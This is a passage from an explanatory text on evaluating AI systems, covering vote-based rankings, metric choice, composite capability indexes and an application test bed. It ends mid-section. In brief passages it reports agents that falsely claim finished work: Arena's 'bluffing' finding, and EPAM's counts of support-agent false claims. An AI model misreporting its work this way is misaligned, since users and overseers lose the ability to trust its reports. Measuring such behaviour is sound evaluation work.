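Changing a system's instructions can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Hong and colleagues added reminders of the task, recall rose by up to 17 percentage points, but the assistants made about 4.6 more unwanted remarks for each minute they should have been silent. Measured by recall alone, this would have looked like a large improvement.

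Ordinary question answering is a poor guide to this ability. Gemini 3.8 Live answered 78% of multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should say in these videos, but gave correct and timely help at only 3.4% of the points where it had to act by itself.

The strictest measure is the share of the 290 videos in which all of a system's responses are correct and none are unnecessary. The best AI system scored 4.5% and the human participants scored 53%. This measure comes closest to what a user wants, but a developer can't tell from it whether the assistant should speak more or less.

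### How votes become a ranking

Arena, formerly LMArena, fits the Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes with the software described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

Suppose voters compare chatbots A, B and C, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 60 to 40 too. The software looks for the strengths that make these votes most probable. At that solution, each chatbot's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C. If C's strength is set at 1, B's is about 1.31 and A's about 1.72, because

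$$100 \times \frac{1.72}{1.72 + 1.31} + 100 \times \frac{1.72}{1.72 + 1} \approx 57 + 63 = 120.$$

The ranking is therefore A, B, C. A's predicted win rate against C is 63%, although A won only 60% of their votes. With one strength per chatbot, the model can't represent a chatbot that does unusually badly against one rival or on one kind of request.

Arena publishes ratings instead of strengths. According to LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, it multiplies the logarithm of each strength by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts the results in the same range as chess ratings. A small lead in rating means winning only slightly more than half of votes. For a 25-point lead, the share is about 54% on the chess scale, or about 52% if the logarithms are natural ones, as the formula literally implies.

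### Different requests, different favourites

Arena also calculates separate rankings for different kinds of request. These are the places of four models on 22 November 2026 in Arena's overall ranking, its creative-writing ranking and its software and IT ranking, with ratings in brackets where the site lists them:

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 (1,527) | 4 (1,518) | 1 (1,549) |
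| Muse Wonder | 4 (1,512) | 12 (1,488) | 3 (1,545) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 (1,502) | 1 (1,525) | Below 15 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 71 | 135 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks eighth overall but first for creative writing, where it leads Muse Wonder by 37 points. It trails Muse Wonder by at least 18 points for software. Software requests account for about a third of all votes and creative writing for about a sixth, so the overall ranking gives software roughly twice as much weight as creative writing.

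First place in a category can be fragile. Fable's lead in creative writing on Arena fell from nine points to four in the two days to 22 November. In March 2026, Arena gave the category's leader a margin of error of 18 points, based on 1,144 votes. GPT-4.5's 64-place gap between its writing and software rankings is much harder to attribute to chance, although models are closely packed in that part of the table.

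### What votes cannot establish

A visitor to Arena who asks which solvent is safe for cleaning a circuit board, and doesn't know the answer, may vote for a response that is confident but wrong. The visitor would discover the mistake only by checking the answer, which Arena doesn't require.

Popularity and measured ability can differ considerably. In *AI's new benchmark rule*, McConnon quotes Arena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos as saying that GPT-4.5 did poorly on many benchmarks, "but people loved it". Angelopoulos takes this as a reason to measure both. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky objects in the same article that the overall ranking "by itself is not actionable", because a thumbs-up gives too little information about why people preferred an answer.

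Votes make more sense where there is nothing objective to check. Nvidia recommends its own voting tool for questions such as which of two captions reads better, but advises using a metric when there is a correct answer and a metric for it. The manufacturer's support chat can mostly be scored with a metric, since the database shows whether a refund was recorded.

Arena itself stopped relying on votes when it began to rank AI agents. The first version of its agent ranking, described in Arena's account of the method, combined five signals:

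1. whether the user marked the task as a success,
2. whether the user's comments contained more praise than complaints,
3. whether the agent fixed mistakes when the user pointed them out,
4. how quickly the agent recovered from its own command errors,
5. whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

The last two come from the computer and don't depend on the user's opinion. The first three still do, and Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who downloads a report and doesn't notice the missing section may well mark the task as a success. (Arena revised the signals in November 2026.)

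### Choosing vision metrics from the problem

Researchers in medical imaging have a more systematic way to choose metrics. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2024) starts with a description of the problem, called a fingerprint, and derives the metrics from it.

The user first decides whether the task is to label a whole image, find objects, mark every pixel of some type of tissue, or mark each object separately. The fingerprint records what matters in practice, such as an exact outline or a correct count. It also covers the structures in the images (such as whether they are tiny or very thin), the data (such as whether one type is rare or the reference labels are uncertain) and the form of the program's output. The user then follows a decision tree from these properties to suitable metrics, usually more than one.

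A brain scan with several lesions shows why the description has to come first. A common metric for marking tissue is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined size. Suppose a scan has one large lesion of 9,000 volume elements (the three-dimensional version of pixels) and nine small ones of 100 each, 9,900 in total. Program A marks the large lesion perfectly and misses all the others. Program B finds all ten but marks only three-quarters of each, 7,425 elements in total. Neither marks any healthy tissue. Their Dice scores are

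$$\text{A: } \frac{2 \times 9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 9{,}900} \approx 0.95, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{2 \times 7{,}425}{7{,}425 + 9{,}900} \approx 0.86.$$

A has the better score even though it misses nine out of ten lesions. It is nearly useless to a doctor who needs to know whether new lesions have appeared, and the right metric for that purpose is the share of lesions found. If the doctor instead wants the total volume of diseased tissue, A is better, because its estimate is 9% too low and B's is 25% too low. The manufacturer has the same problem if its boards have a few long scratches and many pinholes.

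### VIALS-AA: similar scores, different work

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how the newest general models arrive at their answers to questions about images. For *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) wrote 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as blots, cell counts and evolutionary trees. Scientists in the right field find the tasks straightforward, but in August 2026 the two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each answered 26.5% correctly.

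The tied models had different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on evolutionary trees, compared with 29.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Gemini did better on counting cells, 21.7% to 15.9%. For all the models, at least 83% of the errors came from misreading the image, most often by miscounting or mismeasuring.

In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis published *VIALS-AA* (2026), which ran the same questions on newer models. The models could enlarge images and run code to measure them. Each model attempted every task three times, and a task counted only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra. By the same rule, the best models in August had managed less than 17%, though part of the gain may come from the tools.

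Gemini 4 Carbon led in only three of the eight domains. Elsewhere, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had similar scores, 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

In one task, the model has to find the molecular weight of a protein spot, which a scientist reads from the spot's height in the picture. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, but took 18 turns to crop the image, measure pixels, draw reference lines and calculate the weight. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 versions of the image, but gave the wrong range. The extra checking didn't help, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it.

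### Right once or right every time

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Kimi solved 45% of all tasks every time and Astra solved 63%.

In an extreme example of how far such measures can diverge, two models each get 60% of individual answers right. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

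| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Right at least once in three attempts | 60% | $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ |
| Right all three times | 60% | $0.6^3 \approx 22\%$ |

Artificial Analysis requires three correct answers because scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs. That makes sense for a laboratory that acts on the answer directly. If an expert reviews several suggestions and can recognise the right one, a model that solves more problems at least once is more useful, even if it is less consistent.

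Cost varied far more than accuracy. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.02 per task and Grok 4.7 cost $1.77, nearly 99 times as much when calculated from unrounded costs. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06, about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only two points higher.

Equally accurate models can also differ in delay. On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol 93.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. Gemini took 27 seconds per answer, while GPT-6.2 Sol took six and cost about a twelfth as much. Someone waiting for an explanation of one photograph would prefer the faster model, but neither could keep up with a production line that photographs several boards a second.

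### When to split an application class

Some of these cases need another metric, while others need a separate class of use. An assistant that watches over an older person can fail by not speaking at the right moment or by speaking when it should keep quiet, so its profile needs two metrics. Rehearsing a difficult conversation and asking about a delivery are different uses that may need different systems, so they belong in separate classes.

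This suggests splitting a class when its uses would lead a well-informed buyer to choose different systems. Live captions and overnight transcription clearly belong in separate classes, because only captions must appear with little delay. So do counting lesions and measuring their volume, at least when the choice is between programs A and B.

One metric is also too few for chat on a phone without an internet connection. The MNN Team at Alibaba, in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), wanted a language model that would use less than 300 MB of memory and produce at least 200 tokens a second on a tablet. They tried models with about 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest that met both limits had about 300 million. The models at the top of Arena's ranking, which is based on votes, are unsuitable for such a job.

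A change of rank isn't enough to show that one metric is too few. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Arena's creative-writing ranking, but the overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is only seven points behind and would win about 49% of head-to-head votes against it. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $0.05 per task, compared with Fable's $0.24. A buyer who used Gemini 4 Carbon for everything would lose very little by the voters' standards. If the choice were between Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder, the buyer might well want Fable for writing and Muse Wonder for software.

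The right way to divide results by type of use depends on which systems are available, and a new release can make a split necessary or pointless. Benchmark maintainers can probably handle this by recording the type of use for every test item, so that testers can regroup the results later without rerunning the tests.

### How far splitting can go

One objection to splitting is that it has no natural end. Creative writing includes poems and advertisements, and advertisements for circuit boards are unlike those for perfume. Each split also leaves fewer test items per category. Omni-Life covers 12 groups of users and five kinds of scenario. Crossing them would divide the 290 videos in which someone needs help into 60 cells, with fewer than five videos per cell on average.

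Results for categories with few votes or tasks are already unreliable. In the French-language category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-place model had 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38. VIALS has only 23 tasks on evolutionary trees, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 43.5% on them has a margin of error of about 20 points, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of such work.

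The number of items a cell needs can be estimated in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items for each system. For rates of 45% and 55%, that is about 390. Giving both systems the same items usually reduces the number, but 23 would still be too few for a difference of this size.

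The objection is right about the statistics, but the test for splitting does limit how far to divide the results. A finer division is worth making only if it could change someone's choice. If it might, but the cell has too few items to tell, the tester can collect more items or report the cell with its item count and leave the systems unranked.

A compromise is to pull each small cell's result towards the system's overall score. For example, a tester could add 23 imaginary tasks to the 23 on evolutionary trees and assume that each model solves them at its overall rate of 26.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate would fall from 43.5% to 35%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 29% to about 28%. This halves the gap between them and gives a more cautious guide to future tasks. The tester must judge how many imaginary tasks to add, though, and too many would hide the differences that the split was meant to reveal.

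Scores based on few test cases are more useful for ruling systems out than for ranking them. Omni-Life contains 68 points at which the assistant should prevent something from going wrong. MOSS-VL, which handled the most videos without a fault, gave correct and timely help at one of them. If the 68 points are treated as independent, its true success rate is very probably below 8%. A family that needs an assistant to prevent accidents can reject MOSS-VL on that evidence, although 68 points would be too few to distinguish an assistant that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

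## The case for a single number: composite capability indexes

Splitting results by use soon produces more numbers than most people will read. A journalist who wants to know whether language models improved this year can't study sixty results for each model, and neither can a buyer choosing among two hundred models. Composite indexes are for these readers. A composite index is a published score that combines results from a named list of benchmarks, using either stated weights, as in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, or a stated statistical model, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

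### What aggregation is good for

The best argument for an index is that it can track progress for longer than any one test. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the leading models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Newer tests don't separate older models either. As Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires combining several tests.

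Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that progress became almost twice as fast after April 2024. The evidence for this acceleration is weaker, because their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that didn't contain one.

An average also has less random error than its parts. If each test has an independent error of $e$ points and a weight of $w_i$, the error of the average is

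$$e\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

For the nine weights in the current Intelligence Index, the square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.35, so independent errors of three points on every test shrink to about one point overall. Errors that affect all the tests in the same direction, such as those caused by a badly chosen setting for one model, don't cancel.

A fixed list of tests also makes selective reporting harder. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* recounts that when Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model was the best available. A developer can't choose the tests in someone else's index. The ECI does use some scores that developers report about their own models, but Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model did well.

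Developers can still train their models to score well on the tests in an index. Artificial Analysis has responded by raising the weight of tests with private questions or answers in its Intelligence Index from 20% in the summer of 2026 to 60% in October.

Finally, an index can predict other results better than most single tests can. Ho and colleagues tried to predict each model's time horizon, which measures how long a software task can take a human before the model usually fails at it. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Six of those benchmarks did better than the capability score, but each covered at most 13 models, and a good fit is much easier to get by luck with so few.

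### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its index on 27 October. It combines nine benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Items | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
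| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
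| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The index is a weighted arithmetic mean of the scores $s_i$:

$$\text{Index} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the formula includes AA-Omniscience as two scores, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating from pairwise comparisons, so its rating has to be converted to the common scale first.

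Each category counts for a quarter, so the index is also the plain mean of four category scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on CritPt, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58% and 69%. Their science scores are

$$\text{Opus 5.5: } \frac{15 \times 59 + 10 \times 61}{25} = 59.8, \qquad \text{Sol: } \frac{15 \times 58 + 10 \times 69}{25} = 62.4.$$

Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Sol with 55. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 46 overall.

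These scores are for the models' highest effort setting, which lets them work longest on each task. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores 35, one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting. Raising Opus 5.5 from low to highest effort increases its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04.

### What a revision changes

In early August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 63. A month later, under version 4.3, its score was 51. The 12-point drop came from changes to the index, which included removing GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy for the leading models, and adding two harder benchmarks.

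The weights have changed just as fast. In June, GDPval-AA v2 had the largest weight, at 20% of the score. By September its weight was 10%, and version 5 omits it.

Version 5 also changed the order of the leaders. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 under version 4.3. Under version 5, Astra scores 57, while Fable 5.1 is outside the top three and so scores at most 55.

The effect on open-weight models was larger. The best of them was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 and is 12 points behind in version 5. (The best is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced the weights but not yet released them.) Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new to the index, accounts for almost a third of the 12-point gap. Kimi scored 34% on it and Opus 5.5 scored 59%, and because the test has a weight of 15%, that 25-point difference adds 3.75 points. Someone who compared the two versions without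 looking at the tests might conclude that open-weight models had suddenly become much worse.

Making a test harder also lowers its scores. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If Opus 5.5 solves all 30, its 61% on the 40 would be about 78% on the full set.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale.

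### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI can compare models that took different tests. It borrows its method from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope:

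| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range.

Models that took different tests are linked through models that took both. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1:

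1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Call this level 0.
2. A middle model scores 88% on the easy test. The formula gives 88% when capability is 20 points above difficulty, so the middle model is at 20.
3. The middle model scores 27% on the hard test, which means that the hard test is 10 points above it, at 30.
4. A new model scores 73% on the hard test, 10 points above its difficulty, which puts the new model at 40.

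The new model is thus 40 points ahead of the old one, although they were never given the same test. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 98% on the easy test and the old one about 5% on the hard test.

In practice the slopes are unknown as well, and many models and benchmarks overlap. The 2025 version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current version estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses only the scores, not the models' release dates or the computing power that went into them.

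The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places the other models relative to these two.

Unlike the Intelligence Index, the ECI has no hand-chosen weights. The fit gives more influence to the benchmarks that are most informative about capability. The choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without changing any questions.

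### How certain an ECI score is

The fitting method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI publishes their mean and a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The method assumes that some benchmarks are noisier than others and that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's results typically vary by five points around an expected score of 50%, they should vary by three points around 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable it is.

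Three of the Epoch AI estimates illustrate the width of the intervals:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 147.4 to 157.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 150.1 | 147.2 to 156.3 |

GPT-5.5 Pro is clearly ahead of the other two. The order of GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code is close to a coin toss. (The two anchor models have no interval, because their scores are fixed by definition.)

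The intervals are calculated as if the formula were correct. Item response theory assumes that one dominant trait drives all the answers, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, and an interval doesn't show whether that assumption holds.

The size of a gap between scores is also open to dispute. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection barely affects the ranking of models, but it does affect claims that progress has sped up.

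### Evidence for a common factor

One number would be a reasonable summary of these tests if models that do well on one also do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found such a pattern in people's test results and called what the tests had in common "general intelligence". In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found strong positive correlations among the scores of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks.

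Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference between these two medians suggests that mathematics, coding and reasoning tests measure much of the same ability.

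Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models (the first component), then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. Epoch AI found that the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles an ordinary average.

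Half is a lot for one component to explain across dozens of benchmarks, but it leaves the other half unexplained. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because many models had not been run on every benchmark and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. This could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### What remains after the first factor

The rest of the variance is mostly indistinguishable from noise, except for a second component of borderline significance. It has positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights for understanding video, predicting physical events from pictures, and the hardest mathematics problems. The models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

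Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test with images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Vision is therefore one of the areas that a single number fits worst, even among models that can all process images.

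*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the common factor. One is that there is a single underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. The other is that the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Either would produce much the same correlations. The second component is weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models turned out unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

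The difference matters for predicting results on tests outside the index. If one ability underlies performance on every task, a model with a high ECI should do well on most new tasks. But if developers improve each ability separately, the model may not do well on a task that few of them have worked on, such as transcribing speech beside a noisy machine.

### High correlations and close competitors

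Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of models compared. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlations may therefore be less useful to a buyer, who usually compares models from the same few months.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each model's score on a test is the sum of a general ability and a special aptitude for that test, and that both follow bell curves. Among all models since 2019, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and each special aptitude has one of 4. The correlation between two tests is then

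$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 4^2} \approx 0.86.$$

General ability varies much less among this year's leading models, with a standard deviation of perhaps 2 points, so the correlation falls to $2^2/(2^2 + 4^2) = 0.20$. Two models chosen at random swap places between the tests about 17% of the time in the first group and about 44% of the time among this year's leaders, although the tests are the same.

Even at the median correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks would rank about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders if scores follow bell curves.

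### Speech, vision, delay and price

All of this evidence comes from tests of language models. Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as primarily text-based and in English, and tests speech, images and other languages separately. The part of the index closest to a vision test is GDP.pdf, which includes pages with charts and counts for 5% of the score. The 38 benchmarks in the 2025 version of the ECI include a few with images or video, but none with speech.

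Neither a dedicated speech recogniser such as Whisper nor the circuit-board manufacturer's defect detector can take most of these tests, because they don't answer questions. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

Correlations between text benchmarks also provide no evidence about microphone noise, response delay or price. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits speed and price. The most capable, fastest and cheapest systems can easily be different ones. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Claude Opus 5 first for intelligence, Mercury 2 first for output speed at 939 tokens a second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first for latency at 0.35 seconds.

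Price varies widely even between models with similar scores. Under version 5 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task and scores three points below Claude Opus 5.5, which costs about eight times as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Progress* that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so benchmark scores may overstate how much performance per dollar has improved.

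### Separate indexes for other uses

Both organisations now publish narrower indexes as well as general ones. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index covers decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. The manufacturer could use such a model to decide which team should handle a support complaint and whether the complaint is urgent.

Version 2.1 combines six tests. Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 30% to decisions about documents such as invoices and résumés, 10% to choosing when to use software tools, and 15% each to workplace judgements, factual knowledge, reasoning, and consistency when a question is reworded. On every test except the last, a model that gives its chosen answer a probability of $p$ scores

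$$50 \times \left(1 + c - (p - c)^2\right),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a probability of 90% scores 99.5, and a wrong one with the same probability scores 9.5. A wrong answer with a probability of 40% scores 42.

Two models that are both right 80% of the time can therefore get different scores. One that is always 100% confident scores 80 on average, while one that is 90% confident in its right answers and 40% confident in its wrong ones scores 88. The second is more useful in a support centre, because staff can check the messages it is unsure about. The Intelligence Index doesn't measure this kind of calibration. The Decision Index leaves cost and time out of its score and shows them in separate charts.

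Artificial Analysis also reweights its language tests for particular professions. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index but 35% of the Strategy & Ops Index, because people in those jobs spend more of their time on such workflows. A Cyber Index, launched in September 2026, combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix security flaws.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general ECI contained almost none. The scores can't be used to tell whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the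 general index.

### When one number is enough

A single number is enough to answer a question about overall ability when small differences don't matter. The ECI is well suited to showing whether the best language models of 2026 are ahead of those of 2024, and by roughly how much. Either index can also help a buyer remove weaker models from a long list, as long as the job resembles the tests and the gap in scores is well outside the margin of error.

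The manufacturer could use an index in this way for its support chat, but should check what the score contains. A quarter of the Intelligence Index comes from scientific research and advanced physics, which customers asking about deliveries don't need. Without the science category, Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol grows from three points to about five. The larger lead doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would resolve more complaints, or that the difference is worth eight times the price. To find out, the manufacturer would need to test both models on a sample of its own customers' requests and measure task success, delay and cost.

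Neither index helps even to shortlist models for captions or defect inspection. A general language model might have an ECI of 160 but be unable to process sound, and the best detector for scratches on circuit boards may have no ECI at all.

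## A test bed that profiles language models by application

The software company EPAM Systems has built a test bed that evaluates language models at work in complete applications. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, describe the first three:

- A migration agent rewrites programs for Oracle databases so that they run on PostgreSQL, an open-source database system.
- A chatbot answers developers' questions from technical documentation and cites its sources.
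- A support agent responds to tickets and emails by using the office programs Jira, Confluence and Outlook.

None of these is a speech or vision application, so the test bed has no results for captions or defect inspection. In a companion study, *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) do not combine the results of the three text applications into an overall score, because finding the right document, classifying a message and translating a program are different kinds of success.

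### From an application to a profile

Each application runs in its own container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The container supplies the test data, an evaluator that scores the results, and a list of attributes. An attribute is something the application can measure, such as the share of answers with valid citations. Each attribute has a unit, a direction (whether higher or lower is better) and an owner (the application that defines it).

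All containers accept the same few commands, for example to list their datasets or start an evaluation. A team can therefore add an application without changing the central software. The method has eight steps:

1. Define the application's data, settings, evaluator and attributes.
2. Package it as a container, try it on one case and register it.
3. Plan the runs. AI agents propose them, then ordinary code checks the plan and freezes it.
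4. Execute the plan, and record the costs of the tested model, the judge and the planning agents separately.
5. Inspect surprising results, starting with possible faults in the test.
6. Compare only results from the same conditions, and allow for noise.
7. Decide by removing models that miss a minimum requirement and finding the Pareto set of the rest.
8. Publish the profile and watch it for changes.

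Step 3 includes a code check because a planning agent once left out the instruction to use a small subset of the data. The run would have covered all 1,802 files and caused hours of unapproved spending.

### The profile and its empty cells

For a model $m$, the profile $\Psi(m)$ links each attribute $\sigma$ to its measurements:

$$\Psi(m):\ \sigma \mapsto \{(v_1, n_1, \kappa_1, d_1, h_1),\ (v_2, n_2, \kappa_2, d_2, h_2),\ \dots\}$$

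Each measurement consists of a value $v$, the number of samples $n$, the settings $\kappa$, the dataset version $d$ and a code $h$ that identifies the frozen plan. The profile is a partial function, which means it has no value for some attributes. If nobody has measured an attribute, the profile lists it as "not measured".

Two values are comparable if they share an attribute, a dataset version and an evaluation context $\kappa_E$:

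$$v_1 \sim v_2 \iff \sigma_1 = \sigma_2,\quad d_1 = d_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa_E(\kappa_1) = \kappa_E(\kappa_2)$$

The evaluation context covers everything that should stay fixed in a comparison, including the version of the scoring software. It leaves out only what is being compared, such as the model.

Here is a small part of two profiles, with results from the paper. A false claim is a run in which the support agent said it had done the work but had changed nothing. LlamaIndex and CrewAI are software frameworks that connect a model to its tools.

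| Attribute and conditions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of chatbot answers (0 to 1), 15 runs | 0.989 | Not measured |
| False claims in 49 support tasks, with LlamaIndex | 11 | 14 |
| False claims in 49 support tasks, with CrewAI | Not measured | 5 |

The rule forbids comparing the false claims of Haiku (11) and GPT-4o (5), because the frameworks differ. The comparison would make GPT-4o look more than twice as honest, although it made more false claims than Haiku when both used LlamaIndex.

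Writing zero in the empty cells would be just as misleading, because it would give GPT-4o the worst possible score as a chatbot and Haiku a perfect record with CrewAI.

### Levels of evidence

A "success" in the profile can mean anything from the agent's own word to a match with a real database. Grynets and colleagues therefore attach a level of evidence to each result:
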